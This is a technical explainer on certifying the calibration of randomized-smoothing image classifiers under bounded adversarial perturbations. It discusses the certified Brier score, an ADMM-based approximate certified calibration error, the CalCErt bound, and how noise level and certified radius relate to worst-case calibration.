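Emde and colleagues consider only predictions with a certified radius of at least R. An attacker limited to perturbations of size R can change the confidence of these predictions but not the predicted class, so it cannot affect which predictions are correct.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* bounds this movement for the averaged confidence z, using the same reasoning as for votes. Among all base networks whose scores average z around an input, the average can fall furthest for one that gives the class a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Such scores are really votes, so the formula for vote shares applies. For any perturbation of length up to R,

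Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) ≤ confidence under attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

This is the standard bound. Few networks have scores that jump between 0 and 1 like this, and the noisy copies show how much the scores vary. The paper's tighter bound uses that information in three steps.

1. For each threshold s between 0 and 1, let p_s be the share of noisy copies that score at least s. The average score is the area under p_s as s runs from 0 to 1.
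2. Each copy either reaches the threshold or does not, so p_s is a vote share. Under attack it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s) − R/σ).
3. Adding up these lower limits over all thresholds gives a lower limit on the average score. A plus sign in place of the minus gives the upper limit.

The table compares the two bounds for three inputs with the same average score, at R = σ/2 and with unlimited copies.

| Scores of the noisy copies | Average | Standard range | Tighter range |
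|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.70–0.70 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.62–0.78 |
| 70% at 1, 30% at 0 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.51–0.85 |

Both ranges need an allowance for sampling error because the number of copies is finite. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the tighter bound allows each share p_s to be off by 0.006, which widens the range in the first row to 0.68–0.71. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Emde and colleagues found that the tighter method gave narrower ranges throughout. But they used the standard ranges in their first experiments and the tighter ones only in later experiments, so ACCE values are not comparable between the two.

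The certified class comes from the votes and the confidence from the average, and the two can favour different classes, as shown earlier. The standard range then still holds for the highest average score, whichever class has it, but the upper end of the tighter range can fail if another class overtakes the first.

Neither bound involves the true labels, so neither limits calibration error. Confidence could be guaranteed to stay between 0.62 and 0.78 even if only 40% of such predictions were right. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* states that its method gives no guarantee about calibration.

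### The certified Brier score

The labels come in with the certified Brier score (CBS). Let lₙ and uₙ be the lower and upper ends of the range for prediction n. Then, over N predictions,

CBS = (1/N) · [ Σ over right answers (1 − lₙ)² + Σ over wrong answers uₙ² ]

The Brier score averages one term per prediction, and each term depends only on its own prediction, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. A correct prediction adds most when its confidence is as far below 1 as possible, at lₙ, and an incorrect one adds most when its confidence is as far above 0 as possible, at uₙ. This argument requires the predicted class to be certified, because otherwise the attacker could also make correct predictions incorrect.

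Within the ranges, the Brier score cannot exceed the CBS. A real attacker may do less damage, because reaching this bound would require a single network to behave as badly as possible around every input at once. In that case the CBS overestimates the Brier score under attack, but it is still a valid upper bound.

Sampling error slightly weakens the guarantee. With α = 0.001, about ten ranges could be wrong on a test set of 10,000 images, and the certified class could be wrong for about ten more. Each failure adds at most 1/N to the true score, so the expected effect is no more than about 0.002.

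### Why the same confidences need not maximise the ECE

The ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy in each bin, so underconfidence in right answers and overconfidence in wrong ones cancel if both fall in the same bin. To raise the ECE, an attacker has to keep these two kinds of error in different bins.

Suppose there are three equal bins, with edges at 1/3 and 2/3. A right answer has the range 0.7–0.9 and a wrong answer 0.5–0.8.

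| Confidence, right answer | Confidence, wrong answer | Bins | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | Both in the top bin | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | Just below 2/3 | Top and middle | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The confidences in the first row maximise the Brier score. In the second row, the attacker lowers the confidence in the wrong answer, which reduces the Brier score but nearly doubles the ECE. Emde and colleagues note that the ECE at the Brier-maximising confidences can even be lower than the ECE without an attack.

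### Choosing bins and confidences together

The certified calibration error (CCE) is the largest ECE that an attacker limited to R can cause. To approximate it, Emde and colleagues replace the search over perturbed images with a search over confidences within the certified ranges. They give each prediction n and bin m a variable aₙₘ, which is 1 if the prediction is in the bin and 0 if not, and a separate confidence zₙₘ for use in that bin. With cₙ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

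ECE = (1/N) · Σₘ | Σₙ aₙₘ (cₙ − zₙₘ) |

The bin sizes in the usual formula cancel. Maximising this expression is a mixed-integer program, which means an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can vary continuously. Three constraints keep the solution realistic:

- Each prediction belongs to exactly one bin. Otherwise the search could count one large error several times.
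- The confidence zₙₘ lies both within the certified range of prediction n and within the edges of bin m.
- If the certified range does not reach a bin, the prediction cannot be in it. The program sets zₙₘ to 0 in such cases, so without this rule a right answer could enter an unreachable bin with an impossible error of 1.

The paper illustrates the program with two predictions and the same three bins. The first prediction is right, with confidence 0.23 and range 0.1–0.6. The second is wrong, with confidence 0.78 and range 0.5–0.9. (A real two-class model could not have a top score of 0.23, but this does not affect the method.) Before the attack, the errors are 0.77 and 0.78 in separate bins, so the ECE is 0.775. The ranges allow four combinations of bins:

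| Bin of right answer | Bin of wrong answer | Worst confidences | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Middle | 0.10 and 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Bottom | Top | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Middle | Middle | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Middle | Top | 0.33 and 0.90 | 0.78 |

The largest ECE is therefore 0.90. In this example the same confidences also maximise the Brier score, at 0.81.

Emde and colleagues give a correct general formula, but their worked example contains two mistakes and stops before computing a final ECE. The errors of the wrong prediction should be −0.6 and −0.78, but the paper prints them as positive, and a later matrix has 0.66 instead of 0.6. The sign matters because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. With confidences of 0.45 and 0.6 in the middle bin, the errors are 0.55 and −0.6, and the ECE is 0.025. If both errors were positive, it would be 0.575.

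### How the solver searches

There are up to 15⁵⁰⁰ ways to assign 500 predictions to 15 bins, too many to try one by one. Emde and colleagues instead use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into simpler parts and gradually forces their solutions to agree.

Gradient methods cannot handle a variable that must be exactly 0 or 1. *$\ell_p$-Box ADMM* (Wu and Ghanem, 2016) instead uses continuous variables that must end up both in a box and on a sphere. In two dimensions, the box is a square whose corners are the four points with coordinates of 0 or 1, and the circle through those corners touches the square nowhere else. The same holds for a box and a sphere in any number of dimensions, so variables that meet both conditions are exactly 0 or 1.

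The search goes as follows.

1. Spread each prediction evenly over all bins, so that every aₙₘ is 1/M for M bins. Start the confidences at their values without an attack or at those that maximise the Brier score.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the ECE and reduces violations of the constraints.
3. Move one copy of the assignments into the box and another onto the sphere, and move a copy of the confidences into the permitted ranges.
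4. Increase the penalties on any remaining disagreement, and repeat from step 2.

Emde and colleagues recommend rounding a copy of the current solution to a valid one and recording its ECE as ADMM runs. The highest recorded ECE is the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE). In their experiments, ADMM always converged in under 3,000 steps, which took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins on one graphics card.

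ADMM can converge without reaching the maximum. *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2015) gives conditions under which the method converges on difficult problems, but "global" refers to where it may start, not to the quality of the solution. Wu and Ghanem also write that their method does not guarantee a global solution. In practice, starting with the predictions spread evenly over the bins worked much better than starting from a valid assignment.

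### Comparison with a differentiable ECE

Emde and colleagues compared ADMM with two simpler methods. One computes the ECE at the confidences that maximise the Brier score. The other uses gradient ascent on a differentiable version of the ECE from *Meta-Calibration* (2021), in which each prediction belongs partly to several bins. A temperature controls how sharply the bins are separated, and as it approaches zero, this version approaches the ordinary ECE.

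On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, ADMM found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent on the differentiable ECE did. The starting confidences explained over 95% of the variation in gradient ascent's results. A single group of ADMM settings did at least as well as the best of 2,000 gradient-ascent runs in 17 of 19 combinations of dataset, noise level and radius.

In the other two combinations, gradient ascent found a higher value, so ADMM with those settings had missed the maximum. Emde and colleagues therefore ran ADMM with 16 combinations of settings in their later evaluations and kept the highest result. That result is less likely to fall below the maximum, but it still could.

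At large radii, all three methods gave nearly the same result. Wide confidence ranges let the attacker move correct predictions into low-confidence bins and wrong ones into high-confidence bins, so little overconfidence and underconfidence cancels within each bin. Emde and colleagues conjecture that the same confidences then maximise both the ECE and the Brier score.

### How far can the ACCE be from the truth?

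The ACCE may be higher or lower than the CCE. If the search misses the maximum, the ACCE is lower than the largest ECE the ranges allow. But that largest ECE may be higher than anything a real attacker can cause, because the attacker may be unable to move every confidence to the end of its range. The paper's proof that the program is equivalent to the CCE assumes that the ranges are tight. In general, the program's true maximum is only an upper bound on the CCE. It is better to treat the ACCE as an estimate, and Emde and colleagues themselves call it an approximate certificate.

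The CBS bounds the CCE from above without a search. By the earlier inequality, the ECE is at most the average distance between confidence and correctness, which is at most the square root of the Brier score. The CCE is therefore at most √CBS, up to sampling error. The table applies this bound to one of the ImageNet networks that Emde and colleagues evaluated, with σ = 1.

| R | ACCE | CBS | √CBS |
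|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.197 | 0.444 |
| 1.0 | 0.380 | 0.271 | 0.521 |
| 3.0 | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.814 |

The largest ECE the ranges allow lies between the ACCE and √CBS. At R = 3 these differ by only 0.005, so ADMM came very close to the maximum, which supports the conjecture about large radii. At R = 0.05 they differ by 0.31, so √CBS is little help in judging how close ADMM came.

With few bins, the maximum calibration error can also be computed exactly, by a method that Emde and colleagues did not use. In the worst case, each bin is either underconfident or overconfident on balance. Fixing one of these two labels for every bin removes the absolute values from the formula, so we can find the bin and confidence that maximize each prediction's contribution separately. In an underconfident bin, a prediction contributes cₙ minus the lowest permitted confidence, and in an overconfident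 bin, it contributes the highest permitted confidence minus cₙ. Repeating this for every combination of labels and taking the largest total gives the exact maximum.

In the paper's example, three bins give eight patterns. Labelling the bottom bin underconfident and the top bin overconfident gives (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9, as before. Fifteen bins give 32,768 patterns, so 500 predictions take about 250 million simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The result would be a true upper bound on the CCE, up to sampling error. The work doubles with each additional bin, so 100 bins would take far too long to compute. The method also requires fixed bin edges, so it can't use bins that always hold equal numbers of predictions.

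### Which inputs do the bounds cover?

The CBS and the CCE cover only predictions certified at R. An attacker may be able to change the predicted class of any other input, and the calibration error on those inputs could be as high as 1. If 70% of a test set is certified with a worst-case ECE of 0.3, the worst-case ECE for the whole set could be as high as 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

Both measures also concern one finite dataset, so a bound for future inputs would have to account for the difference between the measured ECE and the true calibration error. Ciosek and colleagues obtain such a bound for two-class problems, such as whether an answer is right. They either assume a limit on how much accuracy can rise and fall as confidence increases, or add a little random noise to the reported scores, which forces accuracy to vary smoothly with confidence.

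The usual justification for the first approach assumes that accuracy rises steadily with confidence. An attack can break this pattern by lowering the confidence of right answers and raising that of wrong ones. Adding noise to the scores avoids the assumption, but the resulting bound covers only the kind of inputs in the sample, so a sample of clean images gives no bound for attacked ones.

### A bound for networks without smoothing

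*CalCErt*, a method for medical images, needs no smoothing and works with any trained network whose gradients one can compute. It bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin k separately, for ℓ2 perturbations of length up to R:

error in bin k under attack ≤ Calₖ + εₖ + LₖR

Calₖ is the difference between accuracy and mean confidence on clean calibration images. The sampling term εₖ is the Hoeffding bound described earlier, applied to the images in the bin. The term LₖR limits how far the attack can move the mean confidence. Lₖ is the largest gradient norm of the confidence among the images in the bin, and the gradient norm measures how fast the confidence changes when an image is altered slightly in the steepest direction.

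For example, with 400 images, a clean error of 0.05, Lₖ = 0.4 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.068 + 0.04 = 0.158. The method counts only images whose confidence is at least LₖR from both edges of their bin, so that none can cross into another bin. If a bin is 0.1 wide and R is 0.1, no image qualifies once Lₖ exceeds 0.5.

The evaluation covered 11 medical image classification tasks with R = 0.1, under random noise and four gradient-based attacks. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the calibration images, the bound held in 90 to 99% of bins for vision transformers. Two baselines instead used the calibration error measured on perturbed images as the bound, which held in well under half of the bins in most cases.

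The bound was less reliable under distribution shift. In many tests with vision transformers, it held in at least 60% of the bins, and the highest share was 93%. For an 18-layer convolutional network under PGD, coverage fell from 95% to 23%, while one baseline had 27%.

A loose bound can easily achieve high coverage, since a bound of 1 would cover every bin. For the two smaller transformers on the unshifted tasks, the bound differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. A guarantee that accuracy is within 40 points of a stated 90% confidence would be of little use to a hospital.

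Even with so much slack, the bound failed in 9 or 10% of bins under three of the four attacks on these networks, although the sampling term should fail in at most 5%. Part of the excess may arise because *CalCErt* used one sampling term for all bins, as some held too few images for a stable estimate. The attacks were standard ones designed to change the predicted class, and attacks aimed at calibration could break the bound more often.

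### Where the derivation fails

The term LₖR would be a valid bound if Lₖ were a Lipschitz constant, the largest gradient norm anywhere in the region the attacker can reach (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). *CalCErt* instead measures the gradient only at the original image and describes this as an approximation.

The approximation can be far too low for confident predictions. Suppose a two-class network has log-odds of 4 for an image, and an attacker can lower them by 40 per unit of distance. The confidence is 0.98 and its gradient norm is about 0.71, so at R = 0.1 the approximation gives a maximum fall of 0.07. But the attacker can bring the log-odds down to 0 and the confidence down to 0.50, a fall of 0.48. The approximation is too low because the softmax curve is nearly flat at 0.98 but steep near 0.5. The true Lipschitz constant is 10, which makes LₖR equal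 to 1 and the bound useless.

Measuring the gradient at more points would help but would not guarantee a valid bound. CLEVER, an older robustness score, samples gradient norms at many random points near the input and estimates the largest norm by extrapolation. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that rounding the pixel values before they enter the network defeats this method. The output then changes in tiny steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust even though it is as vulnerable as before.

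*CalCErt* uses the sampling term to bound the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. But Hoeffding's inequality describes how much an average varies between random samples, and an attack is not a random sample. With 1,000 images in a bin, the term is 0.04, but an attacker who makes half of the correct answers wrong in a bin with 90% accuracy lowers accuracy by 0.45. More images would shrink the term further without reducing this loss.

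The two problems are connected. If Lₖ were a true Lipschitz constant, the score of the predicted class could not leave its bin. In any bin above 0.5, that class would remain the top class, so the attack could not change the accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality would only have to cover the difference between the calibration images and new ones, which is what it is meant for.

The Lipschitz-constrained networks described earlier provide such a constant. If the logits are L-Lipschitz, a perturbation of length R can change any class's softmax score by at most (√2/4)·L·R, or about 0.35·L·R. At R = 0.1 and L = 1, this limit is 0.035, so scores near the middle of a bin 0.1 wide are guaranteed to stay in it. At L = 4 the limit is 0.14, which is wider than the bin, so no score has that guarantee. *CalCErt* rules out such networks because it is meant for models that are already trained. A small L also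 reduces accuracy, as the earlier CIFAR-10 results showed.

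## Why do larger certified radii go with worse calibration?

Several separate effects link larger certified radii to worse calibration. For one classifier and a fixed set of predictions, worst-case calibration mathematically cannot improve as the radius R grows. A higher noise level σ slows the deterioration but lowers accuracy, and only experiments can show how much. Networks that certify the most correct predictions at large radii also tend to have the worst certified calibration, and nobody has established why. At the largest radii, much of the reported calibration error comes from the limited number of noisy copies of each input and would appear even with a perfect classifier.

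### Wider ranges make the worst case worse

An attacker who can change an image by up to 0.25 can also make any change of up to 0.1, so the range of confidences an attacker can reach never shrinks as R grows. The table applies the standard bound to an averaged confidence of 0.90, assuming unlimited noisy copies.

| R | Range at σ = 0.25 | Range at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–0.92 |
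| 0.25 | 0.61–0.99 | 0.85–0.94 |
| 0.32 | 0.50–0.99 | 0.83–0.95 |

Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE without an attack is 0. At R = 0.25 and σ = 0.25, the ranges allow an attack to lower the confidence of every right answer to 0.61 and raise that of every wrong answer to 0.99. With 15 bins, the two confidences fall in different bins, and the ECE becomes 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.45. At σ = 1 and the same R, it becomes 0.23. The ECE before the attack is 0 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the width of the ranges.

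The range depends on R and σ only through the ratio R/σ, so a radius is large or small here only relative to the noise level. For example, a confidence of 0.90 has the range 0.61–0.99 both when R = σ = 0.25 and when R = σ = 1.

### Fewer predictions remain at each radius

As the certified radius R grows, the less certain predictions lose their certificates and drop out of published curves of certified calibration, so the set of predictions changes along each curve.

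For example, suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 makes equal numbers of easy and hard predictions and uses the vote share as its confidence. The easy predictions have a vote share of 0.98 and a certified radius of 1.03, and 98% of them are right. The hard ones have a vote share of 0.70 and a certified radius of 0.26, and 60% of them are right. The table gives the certified Brier score (CBS) for each group and for all predictions that still qualify.

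| R | CBS, easy | CBS, hard | CBS, all that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.135 |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.431 | 0.227 |
| 0.30 | 0.025 | – | 0.025 |
| 1.00 | 0.244 | – | 0.244 |

The score necessarily gets worse within each group, but the overall figure falls by almost 90% between R = 0.25 and R = 0.30 because it no longer includes the hard predictions. Someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that the classifier is safest at R = 0.30.

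The same thing happens in real curves, though they are smoother. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Emde and colleagues evaluated, with σ = 0.5, CBS rises only from 0.164 at R = 0.2 to 0.168 at R = 0.5, while certified accuracy falls from 60% to 47%. The ranges widen considerably over this interval, so the loss of less certain predictions probably hides most of the increase in CBS.

To separate the two effects, Emde and colleagues also plotted the CBS for only the CIFAR-10 images that a network can certify at every radius shown. On these images the CBS was much lower and barely rose at small and medium radii. The two curves meet at the largest radius shown because they cover the same images there. Since the curve for the fixed set starts lower and ends at the same point, the usual curve understates how much the worst case deteriorates for a given set of images.

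### More noise helps at large radii but costs accuracy

The width of the range depends only on R/σ, so smoothing with more noise is one way to protect confidence at a given R. Emde and colleagues report the following results for four adversarially trained, smoothed ImageNet networks, using 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 test images. The second column is the ℓ2 limit of the attack used in training.

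| σ | Attack limit | CBS at R = 0.05 | CBS at R = 0.5 | ACCE at R = 0.5 | Certified accuracy at R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.322 | 0.502 | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.178 | 0.234 | 0.363 | 52.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.197 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 38.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.211 | 0.232 | 0.285 | 34.0% |

The network with the least noise has the best CBS at R = 0.05 but by far the worst at R = 0.5. The noise-only networks of Cohen and colleagues show the same reversal. Between R = 0 and R = 0.25, CBS roughly doubles for the networks with little noise but rises by less than half for those with more noise.

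The first increase in noise lowers the ACCE more than the second does, and lowers certified accuracy much less. Going from σ = 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the ACCE at R = 0.5 by 14 points and certified accuracy by 5. Going from 0.5 to 1 lowers the ACCE by another 4 to 8 points but certified accuracy by 14 to 19. With 500 images, the standard error of these accuracies is about 2 points, so the second drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The differences in CBS at R = 0.5 among the last three networks are too small to draw conclusions from.

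The network with the best ACCE gives a correct, certified answer on only a third of the images. Its ACCE is good partly because the metric excludes the images that the network fails to certify.

Comparing the networks at the same ratio of R to σ shows how much of the benefit comes from the ratio itself. At R = 2σ, three of the networks have these results:

| σ | R | ACCE | CBS | Certified accuracy |
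|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.322 | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.542 | 0.352 | 45.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.568 | 0.403 | 28.8% |

The noisier networks are now slightly worse rather than better. More noise therefore seems to help at a fixed R mainly because it makes the same attack smaller in units of σ. In these figures, it does not make the confidence more reliable in any other way.

Choosing σ separately for each input might avoid the compromise. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) choose the σ that maximises each image's certified radius, because an image far from any class boundary tolerates noise that could change the answer for an image near one. Without retraining, this raised the best earlier method's certified accuracy at R = 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

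The usual guarantee then no longer applies, because an attacked image may receive a different σ from the original. Alfarra and colleagues solve this for the predicted class by storing earlier inputs with their certified regions and correcting any later prediction that contradicts them. Their correction does not cover the confidence. The range formula assumes the same σ before and after the attack, so the formula would probably need a separate proof for a classifier whose σ varies between inputs.

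### Even a perfect classifier would look miscalibrated

At large radii, the small allowance for sampling error in the confidence bounds, about 0.006 with 100,000 copies, has a large effect. Suppose a classifier is right on every image and gives the right class a score of 1 on every noisy copy. Its measured confidence is 1, but the bound has to start from 0.994. Under attack, the guaranteed confidence is then only

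Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.994) − R/σ) ≈ Φ(2.5 − R/σ)

The next table gives the resulting worst case for this perfect classifier. The last column is the ACCE of the ImageNet network with σ = 1 and an attack limit of 2.

| R/σ | Guaranteed confidence | Worst-case ECE, perfect classifier | CBS, perfect classifier | ACCE, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
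| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

With unlimited copies, the perfect classifier would have a guaranteed confidence of 1, and its other entries would all be zero. At R = 3σ, the real network's ACCE is 0.81, but the same procedure would give even a perfect classifier 0.69 because it uses a limited number of copies. At R = σ, sampling explains very little of the real network's ACCE of 0.38.

Results with fewer copies support this calculation. Emde and colleagues also evaluated adversarially trained ImageNet networks with 10,000 copies per image. Judging by their certified accuracy, these include the three networks compared above at R = 2σ. Their CBS is 0.43, 0.46 and 0.50, compared with 0.32, 0.35 and 0.40 with 100,000 copies. Their ACCE is 12 to 14 points higher, while the formula predicts a rise of about 17 points for the perfect classifier. Certified calibration figures are therefore comparable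 only if they come from the same number of copies.

The number of copies also affects the certified radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) derives a limit on how much certified accuracy a smoothed classifier loses compared with unlimited copies. But the effect on certificates for the class is smaller when the vote is nearly unanimous, because they use a tighter bound designed for counts. If all 100,000 copies vote for one class, the lower bound on its vote share is 0.99993 instead of 0.994. An operator who uses the vote share as the confidence could also use the tighter bound, which would raise the guaranteed confidence of a unanimous prediction at R = 3σ from 0.31 to 0.79.

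People usually choose σ to maximise certified accuracy at a target radius, which puts that radius in the range where sampling matters most. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best certified accuracy at R = 0.5 comes from σ = 0.25, at R = 1 from σ = 0.5, and at R = 3 from σ = 1. These radii are two or three times σ. (Their table also lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for R = 2, which must be a misprint, because 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level.) Choosing σ this way therefore gives weak guarantees on confidence at the target radius, regardless of the network's calibration.

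### Networks that certify more are worse calibrated at large radii

The comparisons so far varied R or σ. Emde and colleagues also tested whether, at a given R, the networks with the highest certified accuracy are the best calibrated. They computed rank correlations across all their original and fine-tuned networks. A rank correlation is 1 if the networks are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

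At R = 0.05, certified accuracy has a correlation of −0.99 with the CBS and −0.82 with the ACCE. Lower values of both metrics are better, so the networks with the highest certified accuracy are also the best calibrated. At R = 1, the correlations are 0.57 and 0.78, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy tend to be the worst calibrated.

This reversal could be an artefact, because the two radii involve different networks. With σ = 0.25 or less, no prediction has a certified radius of 1, so only the noisier networks are included at R = 1. To check this, the table uses the results that Emde and colleagues print for 22 individual CIFAR-10 networks. It compares the correlations across all 22 with those across the 12 that certify some predictions at R = 1, and across the nine of these 12 with σ = 0.5.

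| Networks | CBS, R = 0.05 | CBS, R = 1 | ACCE, R = 0.05 | ACCE, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as reported | −0.99 | 0.57 | −0.82 | 0.78 |
| The 12 that reach R = 1 | −0.94 | 0.62 | −0.72 | 0.91 |
| The nine with σ = 0.5 | −0.93 | 0.82 | −0.40 | 0.78 |

The reversal still appears when the networks and the noise level are held fixed. The exact values mean little because there are only nine networks, all with the same architecture and training method, but the change of sign is clear.

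The networks at the two extremes of these nine differ in the strength of the attack used in training. The network trained against the weakest attack has a certified accuracy of 66% at R = 0.05 but only 27% at R = 1, where its CBS is 0.22. One trained against the strongest attack has a certified accuracy of 53% at R = 0.05 and still has 37% at R = 1, but its CBS there is 0.47. Its CBS is already higher at R = 0.05, at 0.26 compared with 0.15, so some of the difference is present even at a very small radius.

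Certified accuracy also measures different things at the two radii. At R = 0.05 it is nearly the same as ordinary accuracy, and higher ordinary accuracy directly improves the Brier score. At R = 1 and σ = 0.5, an image counts only if the network classifies at least 97.7% of its noisy copies correctly. A network can score well at this radius by meeting that threshold on a minority of images, even if it gets many others wrong.

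### What the average certified radius rewards

A higher average certified radius (ACR) goes with worse certified calibration at both radii, with no such reversal. The ACR's correlation with the CBS is 0.97 at R = 0.05 and 0.88 at R = 1, and its correlation with the ACCE is 0.87 at R = 0.05 and 0.47 at R = 1. Emde and colleagues report these positive correlations, although one sentence in their discussion can be read as linking poor calibration to a low ACR.

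The noise level probably explains much of this, at least at R = 0.05. Sun and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same adversarial method and found that as σ rose from 0.25 to 1, ACR rose from 0.54 to 0.79 while accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. Across networks with different σ, higher ACR therefore tends to go with lower accuracy, which alone worsens the Brier score.

ACR can also be high for a useless classifier, such as the earlier one that answers "cat" to every input. Sun and colleagues prove that such a classifier can reach an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies. Using σ = 1 and a dataset with two equally common classes, they compare a classifier that always gives the same answer with one that gets every image right with 90% of the votes.

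| Noisy copies | ACR, same answer always | ACR, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. Sun and colleagues did not measure calibration, but it can be computed from the vote shares in this example if they are used as confidences. The constant classifier has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 50%, so its ECE is 0.5. The other classifier has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 100%, so its ECE is 0.1. The classifier with the higher ACR is therefore worse on both accuracy and calibration.

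This happens because the radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Raising the vote share on one image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the ACR as raising the radius of another image from 0 to 0.76. An image adds nothing if the right class stays below half of the votes, however much its share improves.

Training methods that achieve a high ACR favour easy images. Sun and colleagues measured each image's influence on the network's parameters by the size of its gradient. With noise-only training at σ = 0.5, easy images had 0.45 times as much influence as hard ones. With CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR on CIFAR-10, they had 4.28 times as much.

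They then built a method that openly exploits this bias. It discards images that the network still finds hard after some initial training, trains more often on the easiest ones, and searches for noise that can still fool the network on those easy images. This gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10. The results at σ = 1 were as follows.

| Training | ACR | Accuracy | Certified accuracy, R = 1 | Certified accuracy, R = 2.5 |
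|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 23.8% | 2.3% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 31.0% | 14.2% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 16.1% |

A radius of 2.5 at σ = 1 requires a vote share of more than 0.99. The last method gives a nearly unanimous and correct vote on seven times as many images as noise-only training, but it misclassifies almost 10% more of the test set. Sun and colleagues count the gains at large radii as real progress, but they object to a single average that hides the losses.

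The effect of this on confidence can only be inferred. Higher vote shares on right answers are not a calibration problem, and may even correct the underconfidence that heavy noise can cause. Wrong answers are the concern, because Sun and colleagues found that methods with a high ACR push the vote share of the true class towards 0 as well as towards 1. If nearly all the other votes go to one wrong class, the classifier is confidently wrong and has a large certified radius. If they are spread over several classes, the leading class has a low vote share and the classifier may abstain. The published distributions cover only the true class, so they don't show which happens more often.

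### Do large margins cause overconfidence?

Emde and colleagues suggest that the conflict at large radii comes from margins, meaning the top class's lead over the runner-up. Large margins raise both certified accuracy and average certified radius (ACR), but they may also make a network overconfident. The researchers leave this question for future work.

For right answers, the argument leads to the opposite conclusion, because the worst an attacker can do is lower the confidence, and a larger margin limits how far it falls. At R = 2σ, with unlimited copies, a vote share of 0.977 is just enough for a certificate, and an attacker could lower it to 0.50. A vote share of 0.99 can fall only to 0.63, and one of 0.999 only to 0.86.

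At every radius R, an attack can lower the vote share of a right answer that only just qualifies to about 0.5. The drop is larger at larger radii because the share starts higher, at 0.69 for R = σ/2 and 0.977 for R = 2σ.

For wrong answers, a large margin does make things worse. The table gives the worst case for predictions that only just qualify.

| R/σ | Vote share | Right answer falls to | Wrong answer rises to |
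|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At R = 2σ, a wrong answer adds 1 to the sum in the CBS and a right answer adds 0.25, so right answers contribute more in total only if they make up over 80% of qualifying predictions. A network that gains certified accuracy by becoming more unanimous in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, could therefore have a high CBS for the reason Emde and colleagues suggest.

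Another possible reason is too little confidence. The certificate for the class depends on the votes, and the averaged confidence can be low even when the votes are unanimous. Suppose all noisy copies of an image vote for the right class, half of them with a score of 0.8 and half with 0.4. The class has the largest radius the method can certify, but its averaged confidence is only 0.6. At R = 2σ, that confidence could fall to 0.41 even under the tighter bound, or to 0.29 with 100,000 copies. The certificate guarantees that the class's vote share stays above 0.5, but there is no such guarantee for its averaged confidence.

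Adversarial training tends to produce networks of this kind because it makes answers more stable and lowers the scores. Training against a stronger attack could therefore raise certified accuracy at large radii and worsen the CBS without any overconfidence. This explanation would fit the nine networks with σ = 0.5 equally well.

The published figures are not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. The network trained against the strongest attack has a CBS of 0.47 at R = 1. If the confidence of its right answers could not fall below 0.5, each would contribute at most 0.25 to the average, so at least 29% of its certified predictions would have to be wrong. If fewer are wrong, the confidence of some right answers must be able to fall below 0.5. Emde and colleagues don't report how many certified predictions were wrong.

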